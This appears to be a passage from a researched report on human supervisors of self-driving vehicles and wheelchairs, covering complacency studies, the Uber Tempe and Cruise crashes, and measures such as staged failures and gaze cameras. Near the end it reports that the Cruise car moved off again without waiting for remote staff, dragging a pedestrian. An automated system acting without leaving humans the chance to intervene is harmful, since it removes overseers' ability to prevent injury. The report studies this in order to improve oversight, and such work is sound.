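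The 28% figure shouldn't be applied directly to public trials. All the drivers worked for Volvo, a backup safety driver was on board, and some participants said that hitting a target on a test track probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Someone who sees a real child has a much stronger reason to brake. The sample of 76 drivers is also small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. But these drivers knew they were in an experiment, had been told to supervise, and had been doing so for only half an hour, which ought to have made them more attentive than a supervisor who has worked dozens of shifts.

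Two follow-up analyses help to separate the failures. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) timed the reactions of 76 drivers in the same kind of test and found that those who crashed were generally later at every step of their response. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson looked for warning signs before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, responded slowly to reminders, or kept their gaze concentrated on the centre of the road. The last result is more surprising because staring straight ahead looks attentive, but drivers who are really following the traffic keep glancing around.

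*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports similar results from a simulator. Drivers either drove manually or supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. When the car was driving, they began responding to hazards later and had less time left before a collision. Most of those driving manually acted before a hazard had fully developed.

None of these tests involved wheelchair supervisors, but the habit behind the crashes is easy to acquire on a pavement. A chair in a busy corridor may avoid hundreds of people in a day, and each time the supervisor sees that waiting was right. When the chair fails to detect someone, a supervisor who waits for it to brake has only a fraction of a second left to stop it.

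### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was a safety driver, whom Uber called the vehicle operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's sensor data and a video of the driver's face, so its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually exact account of a missed intervention.

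| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | It had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
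| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

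The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) for most of this time and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement.

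Uber deliberately limited the car's automatic braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited a second to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but gave no alert when that second began. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, but would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In effect, Uber accepted more missed braking in exchange for fewer unneeded stops, and relied on the operator to brake when the software didn't.

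The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. She would have noticed the pedestrian at the latest when the car came out of a bend, 74 metres away and 3.9 seconds before impact. At the braking rate that police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which by the stopping formula leaves about 2.6 seconds to react. The model of Zhang and colleagues predicts that a driver in this position would react in about 2.2 seconds. An average attentive operator would therefore have stopped in time, with less than half a second to spare.

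Even a late reaction would have helped a lot. In Volvo's simulations, its standard emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, though, and a person takes longer than the automatic system to reach full braking.

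The operator, whom Arizona prosecutors later charged, told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded events, but the tablet's data show no such input. Her phone account was streaming a television show from 9:16 pm until after the crash at 9:58. She spent almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

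She failed to look at the road, which is different from the slow decline in attention that Mackworth measured. The streaming began before the car reached the public road. On the previous lap, only about 15 minutes into the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. People also use phones in ordinary cars, but nobody steering for themselves can look away for that long at that speed and stay in lane. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving, which gave her good reason to expect that the car would manage.

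### What the company had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one ready to take over and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. According to the NTSB, this removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian and whose presence reminded the driver of the job. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet, a competing task of the kind that laboratory results link to complacency.

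Uber filmed each operator but rarely checked the recordings, and then mostly after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because managers checked so rarely, the true number was probably higher, and Uber should have realised from these cases that phone use was common among the operators it relied on as its last safeguard.

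Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. No colleague had reported her, and in late 2017 she had received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and nobody whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed included the company's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency.

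### Whether professionals do better

Laboratory volunteers have little or no training and nothing at stake. A company can select and train its supervisors, tell them that the prototype will fail, and keep their shifts short. It is reasonable to expect these supervisors to do better than the volunteers, and some evidence suggests that they do.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed reports that companies testing self-driving cars had filed in California. When the software disengaged or test drivers chose to take over, the drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond, less than a third of the average Zhang and colleagues found. Uber's record before the Tempe crash also contains few serious failures. From September 2016 until that crash, the company logged 37 crashes and incidents with the software driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test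 car was the striking vehicle in only two, hitting a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, where the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The software was poorly equipped to predict what these pedestrians would do, so some of those encounters presumably ended safely because an operator was watching.

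Neither set of figures shows how often professionals miss a failure. The companies reported the California reaction times themselves, and those times, like the experimental averages, exclude drivers who never reacted. Uber's list covers collisions but omits dangers that operators corrected and lapses that did no harm. In the California data, reaction times grew longer as the cars accumulated miles, a possible sign of complacency.

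The operator in Tempe stopped paying attention even though she had been on duty at the wheel for only about 45 minutes and showed no sign of fatigue. She had also completed a three-week course that included practice with dummies of jaywalking pedestrians. One case can't establish how often this happens, and the evidence for Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts also become complacent comes mostly from aviation and process control. Shorter shifts should limit the decline in attention during a shift, but they do much less when a supervisor arrives already convinced that the device will cope because it did on earlier shifts.

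## What makes human oversight more effective

A supervisor who trusts a device too much needs a different remedy from one who is tired or whose button doesn't work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell these problems apart. It argues that a person overseeing an automated system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have an action available that would avert the harm (causal power), know enough about the situation to see when and how to act (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests (fitting intentions).

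### The four conditions and the stop control

A supervisor who has only a stop control can avert harm if the danger comes from the device's own movement and standing still is safe. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A working button is also much less effective if the supervisor presses it late. In the earlier example, a wheelchair moving at 6 km/h needs 1.4 metres for an emergency stop, so once it is closer than that to a child, pressing the button can only make the collision gentler.

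Epistemic access is usually the weakest of the four. A supervisor walking behind the chair can see a child but can't tell whether the chair has detected the child. Misplaced trust is also a problem of epistemic access. The Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at were able to brake and presumably wanted to avoid it, but they were wrong about what the car would do.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so dull to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling the overseer to concentrate won't solve this, because the job itself causes it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the task stimulating and giving the overseer some autonomy, which is difficult when the only task is holding a button.

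Supervisors may lack fitting intentions because a stop can jolt a passenger, spoil a demonstration or require a written explanation. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make people more attentive, but that people who expect to justify an override may hold back. An engineer who supervises their own software also has a conflict of interest, because every stop counts against the software. An organiser can reduce the pressure not to intervene by reviewing a random sample of close encounters, including those in which the supervisor did nothing.

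Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So a supervisor who lacked one of them isn't responsible in this sense, whatever their job title, and responsibility may lie with whoever designed the job. People seem to feel this too, since in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash if they had no meaningful choice.

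The four conditions help an organiser see what is missing, but they don't show how much of each is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave that open because it depends on the setting.

### What more automation does to the person watching

The most direct evidence on how automation affects the people who oversee it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

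Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each one. They calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more automation always went with worse results) to +1 (always better). The average correlation with performance was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34, from nine experiments, when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). The correlations measure how consistently performance or awareness rose or fell, but not by how much.

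The harm seemed greatest when the automation began to choose actions instead of only supplying information. In experiments where it did, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a research group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors.

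A self-driving device chooses and carries out its own actions, so its supervisor is on the unfavourable side of that line. But the experiments measured how well people resumed a task by hand, which is more like the job of a safety driver who has to steer out of trouble than that of someone who only has to press a stop button. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that such experiments can predict performance in complex real systems, though supervising one slow wheelchair is simpler than most of the work they have in mind.

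Losing awareness of the situation matters for a supervisor with a stop control. Mica Endsley, the American engineer whose definition many studies use, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor who perceives a child may still not understand that the device has failed to detect them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser. When the adviser failed, those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to people shifting from actively working on a problem to passively following the machine's solution.

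Oversight also depends on what else the supervisor is doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, concluded that situation awareness deteriorates when drivers of automated cars take up other tasks. It also noted that drivers who still have to steer have less opportunity for this. Later evidence on partly automated cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies find an unhealthy level of mental workload, while others find about the same level as in manual driving.

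### Trains, aircraft and factory robots

Train drivers can also go for long periods with little to do, and railways don't rely on their alertness alone. A vigilance device requires the driver to respond at intervals and applies the brakes if they don't. With the usual German device, the driver must briefly release a pedal at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a horn sounds, and after about five seconds the train brakes. Braking is a reasonable response on a railway because signals keep other trains away from one that has stopped.

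Such a device shows that the driver can respond but not that they are looking at the track. The simpler dead-man's pedal doesn't always show that the driver can respond. In 2003, a train driver had a heart attack at Waterfall, near Sydney, and the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The train derailed on a bend, killing seven people. A guard on board could have applied an emergency brake but didn't.

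A radio stop control could also prompt the supervisor to respond every 30 seconds. This would catch a supervisor who had fainted but do little about one who glanced at a phone, since a wheelchair moving at 1 m/s covers 30 metres between prompts. ORR, the British rail regulator, warns that repeating the same route within a shift can add to fatigue, and many trials consist mostly of such repetition.

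Airline crews divide the work, with one pilot flying and the other monitoring. Alarms warn them of high ground and other aircraft, and at cruising height they usually have far more time to respond than a wheelchair's supervisor. If the aircraft's speed or path is outside fixed limits at a set height during landing, the crew is supposed to climb away and try again (a go-around), even if the landing looks salvageable. A wheelchair trial could copy this by requiring a stop whenever the chair comes within a set distance of a person without slowing down, so the supervisor wouldn't have to guess what the chair is about to do. A written rule isn't enough, though, since the Flight Safety Foundation found in its study of go-around decisions that crews abandoned only about 3% of the approaches that broke the limits.

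Factories mostly avoid the problem by keeping people away from the robot. Opening a gate in the fence stops the robot, so nobody has to notice that someone has come in. When a technician guides a robot by hand from inside the fence, ISO's standard for industrial robots limits it to 250 millimetres per second, and the technician holds a three-position switch that stops it. A wheelchair at 1 m/s moves four times as fast, and the people around it don't have a stop switch.

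Railways and factories protect people mainly by making a lapse of attention trigger a stop or by making it harmless. Trial organisers can use some of the same methods, such as adding a simple bumper or proximity sensor that stops the device independently of the driving software. But they can't rely on an empty track or a fence, so the supervisor's attention matters more in a public trial than on a railway or in a factory.

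### A second person and shorter shifts

A second person can take over distracting tasks, such as keeping the log or talking to passers-by. SAE recommends two people in each test vehicle, to share the workload and keep each other attentive, according to Gardnerweb's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommends at least two during early testing. AVSC (2019) adds that each should have defined duties, but either must be free to raise a concern.

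The laboratory evidence for adding a second supervisor is less encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared pairs with individuals in a flight simulation and found them equally likely to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported. Two supervisors can miss the same failures because both get bored when little happens and both are reassured by a device's good record. If each misses 10% of failures independently, both will miss only 1%, but if the second misses half of the failures that the first one misses, the pair misses 5%.

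A second supervisor roughly doubles the cost of staffing a device. Giving that person their own stop control costs little by comparison, and without one they can only shout. They also need clear permission to use it without asking first.

Shift limits help by ending a watch before attention falls too far. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the surroundings and the maturity of the software. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for this job, and refers organisers to the legal limits for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews. Those limits range from 8 to 12 hours, but they are for people who mostly operate something rather than watch it. Mackworth's volunteers, whose only task was to watch, kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

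AVSC's breaks take up about 11% of working time. Alternating half-hours on and off would take up 50%, unless two people took turns with the stop control and the logbook. Taking turns would give a two-person crew a second benefit at no extra cost.

### Cameras, training and staged failures

A gaze camera tracks the supervisor's eyes and sounds a warning if they leave the road for too long. AVSC recommends this kind of monitoring, with regular reviews of the recordings if the system gives no live warnings. In its 2023 code, the UK government also expects organisers to monitor safety drivers' awareness and record distraction. In the Volvo experiment, such warnings stopped long glances away from the road but didn't prevent every crash. Cameras therefore help supervisors notice dangers but are much less help in deciding what to do.

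Cameras also work best on someone sitting in a fixed seat. A supervisor walking behind a delivery robot constantly turns their head, so they would need to wear eye-tracking glasses. Filming supervisors throughout their shifts intrudes on their privacy, and if warnings go off too often, supervisors learn to avoid triggering them instead of watching the traffic.

Training on known failures is meant to correct misplaced trust. AVSC recommends a briefing at least once a day on the device's current limitations and any change to its software. Being told about limitations is less effective than experiencing them, as the Volvo drivers who had classroom training showed. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still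 not completely. Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the errors that automation encourages made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported, the error closer to a missed intervention.

Organisers can also cause failures deliberately. On a closed course, an engineer can switch off the chair's obstacle detection without warning and put a dummy in its path. The supervisor then sees failures more often, much as airport screeners see more weapons when software inserts images of fake ones among real bags. Organisers can then measure the share of staged failures that the supervisor catches. AVSC recommends such exercises in initial and refresher training but says that organisations should never carry out fault-injection evaluations on public roads. The exercises therefore require time on a track, where supervisors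 may be more alert because they expect a trick.

A supervisor's attention can be tested harmlessly in public. The transmitter could vibrate at random times, with the supervisor pressing a separate button in response, or a colleague could stand on the route holding a coloured card for the supervisor to report. Both tests would measure whether the supervisor notices things, but not whether they would stop the chair.

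### Speaking aloud and seeing the device's plan

In a spoken commentary, the supervisor names each hazard and predicts what the device will do, such as "child on the left, chair should slow". This makes watching active rather than passive, which Endsley and Kiris found protective. A colleague can also hear when the supervisor falls silent. Japanese railway staff similarly point at signals and call out what they show. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, doing both cut errors in a simple task from 2.38 to 0.38 per 100 actions.

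That task required people to act, though, and talking uses some of the effort needed for watching. Young, Chapman and Crundall found that people responded more slowly to hazards in driving videos while commenting aloud (*Producing a Commentary Slows Concurrent Hazard Perception Responses*, 2014). Commentary is probably more useful in training, or for a few minutes at a time, than throughout a shift. Passengers may also find it alarming.

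A screen that shows what the device has detected addresses the supervisor's main problem more directly. In the earlier example, if the screen shows at 6 metres that the wheelchair hasn't detected the child, the supervisor has about 1.6 seconds to spare instead of 0.35, because they don't need to wait for the point where the wheelchair should start braking.

Showing only the chair's intended path would help much less. At 6 km/h, the faster planner on Mandel and colleagues' wheelchair covers only the next 2.8 metres, but the supervisor in the example needs 3.4 metres to stop the chair. A path running through the child would therefore appear on the screen too late.

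A supervisor who looks at a screen has to look away from the child. A light or tone that confirms each detected person would avoid this but would be tiresome in a crowd. It is not yet clear from measurements whether such displays help. Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of display quality in their 18 experiments, but they cautioned that they had too little data to rule one out. A display can also give false reassurance, since a device may detect a person and still misjudge where they are going, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

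### What the professional guidance rests on

Most of the published guidance concerns safety drivers in cars. SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, and SAE calls it preliminary. The 2019 edition, as Standards.ie quotes it, left out remote test driving because too little was known to give even preliminary guidance. AVSC (2026) has since published a practice on training remote assistants.

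The British guide PAS 1884, BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, is the closest fit for someone walking beside a pod or wheelchair, because it covers supervisors who keep the vehicle in sight from outside. Its training topics include unexpected vehicle behaviour, minimal risk conditions and the criteria for abandoning a test.

Experiments support some of these recommendations. The laboratory work on complacency supports AVSC's ban on personal phones and its view that the safety driver should have no other duty. The work of Bahner and colleagues supports practice with real failures. Evidence also supports gaze warnings, but it is stronger for their effect on where people look than on whether they intervene.

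Other recommendations rest on judgement. AVSC cites no experiment showing that breaks should come every two hours, that drivers need three years' experience, or that two people catch more failures than one. It also recommends using interviews and questionnaires to find recruits who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it, but cites no evidence that these methods predict who will intervene in time. These rules may be sensible, and some have to be set before the research exists. But the agreement between AVSC's guide and J3018 adds little support, because SAE International (2020) revised J3018 specifically to incorporate AVSC's text.

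### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American technology policy researcher, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets the organisations behind them shift the blame to the overseer.

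A trial supervisor could create the same false sense of security that Green described in writing about government decisions. In a BSI survey, 59% of people said they would feel more confident as passengers if they knew that a safety operator on board could intervene. They would feel just as confident with an operator who misses half of all failures, because they have no way of knowing the miss rate.

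Testable requirements can make human oversight more effective. An inattentive person can satisfy a rule that a trained supervisor must be present, but not a rule that the supervisor must catch a given share of staged failures. BSI's 2026 specification partly addresses this by requiring that organisers can rely on their safety drivers.

Proving that a supervisor reliably catches failures takes more tests than organisers might expect. A supervisor who catches 20 staged failures out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 catches in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. These results apply to ordinary shifts only if the staged failures resemble real ones and the supervisor is as alert as during the test.

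This reply accepts much of the objection, since Green also wants evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to. An organiser who can't produce that evidence may still send a supervisor out with the device, but must then show that the trial would be safe enough without one.

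## When stopping does not prevent harm

Even when a supervisor notices a danger, decides correctly and presses the button in time, someone can still get hurt if the stop doesn't end in a safe state. The braking itself can injure a passenger. The stopped device can be in the path of something that is still moving. The software can set off again before the danger has passed, or a person can restart the device too early. There is a well-documented incident of each type. Nobody died, and three of the four devices were stationary or moving no faster than a jogger, so these incidents are closer to the risks of a wheelchair or delivery robot than most car crashes are.

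### A fall caused by the brakes

On 20 February 2020, a self-driving shuttle made by the French company EasyMile was carrying two passengers and an operator through Linden, in Columbus, Ohio, when it braked suddenly. A woman fell from her seat and suffered minor injuries (WOSU, 2020). The shuttle had been moving at 7.1 mph (11 km/h). Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the trial, reported in *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024) that EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. The shuttle constantly checks its condition against a set of rules, known as the safety chain, and stops when something doesn't match.

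EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), and added that trams and subway trains brake more abruptly. A steering fault can get worse, so stopping was reasonable, but it didn't have to be so sudden. Braking at 1.5 m/s², which is gentle for a road vehicle, the shuttle would have stopped within 3.4 metres. The operator couldn't have prevented the fall, because a stop control can trigger a stop but can't soften or cancel one that the device has triggered.

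Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. The shuttles could still run without passengers, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Before the shuttles could carry passengers again, EasyMile had to install seat belts, signs and an audio warning about sudden stops. It also had to train operators further, measure their performance and give them an alternative remote control for manual driving.

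Of these measures, the seat belts do most to prevent the same injury, since a warned passenger still doesn't know when the shuttle will brake. EasyMile also adjusted the safety chain to trigger fewer sudden stops. That reduces falls, but each rule that tolerates a larger deviation also lets the shuttle keep running longer with a real fault. Smart Columbus told passengers that the shuttle would still sometimes stop unexpectedly after the changes.

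### How hard a wheelchair should brake

The best evidence on braking in self-driving wheelchairs is the study by Jeong and colleagues, who had 20 people ride one along a straight corridor. The riders experienced five braking rates in random order, rated each from 1 to 7 for safety and for how much they liked it, and then chose the best and the worst. The last column of the table adds the braking distance from 6 km/h, calculated from the stopping formula without reaction time.

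| Braking rate | Safety rating | Preference rating | Riders who chose it as best | Riders who chose it as worst | Braking distance from 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | 5.55 | 4.70 | 3 | 4 | 6.9 m |
| 0.4 m/s² | 5.95 | 5.85 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 m |
| 0.6 m/s² | 5.50 | 5.35 | 7 | 0 | 2.3 m |
| 0.8 m/s² | 3.90 | 3.70 | 1 | 5 | 1.7 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 4.10 | 3.75 | 1 | 11 | 1.4 m |

Jeong and colleagues recommend braking at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s². Riders rated 0.2 m/s² about as safe as 0.6, and safety ratings dropped clearly between 0.6 and 0.8. However, four riders liked the gentlest braking least, perhaps because a chair that barely slows doesn't seem to be responding.

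The riders were all able-bodied and in their twenties. They wore helmets, had half an hour of training and knew they were there to test the brakes. The study recorded what they thought of each stop but didn't measure how far their bodies moved. A healthy rider who feels the chair slow down tenses their back and abdominal muscles and stays upright. Someone with a high spinal cord injury or a muscle disease may be unable to do this and may depend on the backrest for support.

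A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Treat the upper body as a rigid block that pivots at the hips and leans back against the backrest at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical. Gravity holds the block against the backrest, and braking tips it forward. It leaves the backrest when

$$a > g\tan\theta$$

where $a$ is the braking rate and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². With the backrest reclined by 5 degrees, the limit is 0.86 m/s², so the rider would stay in place at 0.8 and fold forward at 1.0. On a ramp that descends one metre in twelve, which is nearly 5 degrees, the slope cancels almost all of the recline and the limit falls to about 0.04 m/s². Even the gentlest braking in the study would then tip the rider forward. Real riders have arms, and many have some muscle control or a chest strap, so the model exaggerates the danger for most of them. But the corridor was level, and the ratings offer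 no guidance for ramps.

The study is therefore better evidence of which braking is too harsh than of which is safe. If fit young people dislike braking at 0.8 m/s², a frail passenger is unlikely to tolerate it better. But young people's approval of 0.4 m/s² doesn't show that a passenger with poor trunk control can stay upright at that rate. Trial organisers would have to test that with such passengers, starting with gentle braking and with someone ready to catch them.

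Gentler braking spares the rider a jolt, but it also increases the risk to people in front of the chair. If the chair braked at 0.4 m/s² instead of 1.0 in an emergency, it would need another 2.1 metres to stop from 6 km/h, and could hurt a child it would otherwise have missed. A chest strap reduces this conflict because it lets the chair brake harder without throwing the rider forward, whereas a lap belt holds only the hips. Driving more slowly also helps, since at 3.5 km/h, the speed of the Changi chairs, the gentler braking adds only 0.7 metres.

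### Hit while standing still

An articulated lorry reversing into an alley hit a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. The shuttle, a Navya Arma with no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying seven passengers and an attendant. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) describes how the shuttle detected the lorry ahead at 45 metres, began to slow down at 30 metres and, as programmed, almost stopped about 3 metres away. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution when the shuttle was moving at less than 1 mph. The lorry kept moving, and its front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds after the shuttle had stopped. Nobody was hurt.

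The shuttle's software had detected the obstacle and stopped the vehicle. City officials said that day that the shuttle "did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017), but stopping protects a vehicle from a moving lorry only if the lorry's driver also stops. This driver had seen the shuttle and assumed that it would stay a reasonable distance away. He then looked to the other side, where a pedestrian was in the alley.

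The attendant could have used a controller to drive the shuttle manually or sound a horn, but the controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He and the passengers waved instead, and he banged on the window. He told investigators that he considered switching to manual driving but had very little time, and that manual mode wasn't meant for emergencies. That was also the policy of Keolis, the shuttle's operator.

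The attendant might have been able to back the shuttle away in those eleven seconds if he had been holding the controller. The lorry moved only about 3 metres in that time, an average of 1 km/h, so even a slow retreat would have outpaced it if the road behind was clear. But the emergency stop had switched off the motor, and he would have had to reverse that first. Sounding the horn would have been quicker and safer than driving, but the NTSB notes that the attendant couldn't easily do that either. It named the lorry driver's reversing and his expectations of the shuttle as the probable cause, and the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control as a contributing factor. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

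Like this attendant, a supervisor with only a stop control would have had nothing left to do after pressing the button. Someone walking beside a delivery robot can at least shout to a reversing driver. A horn on the transmitter would be a cheap addition, but its button would have to be impossible to confuse with the stop.

### Moving off with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car should have stayed still after it stopped. It was in commercial service with nobody on board, so the case illustrates what software can do after a stop but doesn't test a human supervisor. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

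The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It moved off again 0.05 seconds later because the software had classified the collision as a side impact and was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped because it detected that a wheel was slipping, but it did not recognise that a person was causing the slip. If it had not detected the slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

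The engineering consultancy Exponent found that three errors combined to start the car moving, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the vehicle had hit her, and got its own location wrong. But a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

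Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. They couldn't have objected in advance, because the software didn't require approval and left no time for anyone to refuse it. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until the position of every vulnerable person is known, including anyone who might be under the car. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

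He also argues that a supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible even if the supervisor had only a stop button, though they would have had to press it before the car moved off or soon after. The ISO rule for emergency stops would then have required the car to stay put until someone reset it. That rule applies only when a person has pressed the button. The car's own emergency braking had no such lock, so the software could cancel the stop as soon as the car had halted.

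A lock that engages after any suspected collision would close this gap. An independent panel reviewed the fall on the EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, and Smart Columbus adopted a similar rule for its operators. After an incident, they were to limit movement unless a supervisor or the police told them to move, and then to drive only in manual mode.

### The restart in Tokyo

A person can also set off too soon. On 26 August 2021, Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo athlete, walked into the side of a Toyota e-Palette, a small self-driving bus, on a crossing in the Paralympic athletes' village in Tokyo. He hurt his left leg and couldn't compete, as the BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reported.

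Japan's accident investigation committee for self-driving vehicles (自動運転車事故調査委員会) examined the vehicle's data and video. Its *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023) shows that the bus was driving in automatic mode at about 6 km/h shortly before it stopped. In that mode the operator couldn't steer or accelerate. He had two buttons on a touch screen, GO and SLOW DOWN, and a physical emergency stop. Early accounts were misleading. Autoblog's *Toyota restarts self driving vehicles in Olympic village* (2021) quotes Toyota's chief executive as saying that the operator had been using a joystick to turn the bus at 1 or 2 km/h.

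| Seconds before standstill | What the bus did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 to 9 | Slowed down because it had detected someone else near the crossing | Looked ahead, then to both sides |
| 9.1 | Had almost stopped, then set off again | Pressed GO |
| 5 | Gained speed | Looked towards the athlete |
| 4 | Began to enter the crossing | Looked ahead |
| 2.2 | Continued at just over 6 km/h for another 0.6 seconds, then slowed | Leaned to look at the athlete and pressed SLOW DOWN |
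| 1.3 | Detected the athlete within 50 cm of its side and applied the normal brakes | Held the top of the control panel |
| 1.0 | Detected him within 30 cm and applied the emergency brakes | Held the top of the control panel |
| 0.9 after standstill | Lost all power | Pressed the emergency stop |

Toyota (2021) wrote that the operator "also applied the emergency brakes" and that the collision happened before the bus had stopped completely. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that he pressed the emergency stop before the collision, when he actually pressed it after the bus had stopped.

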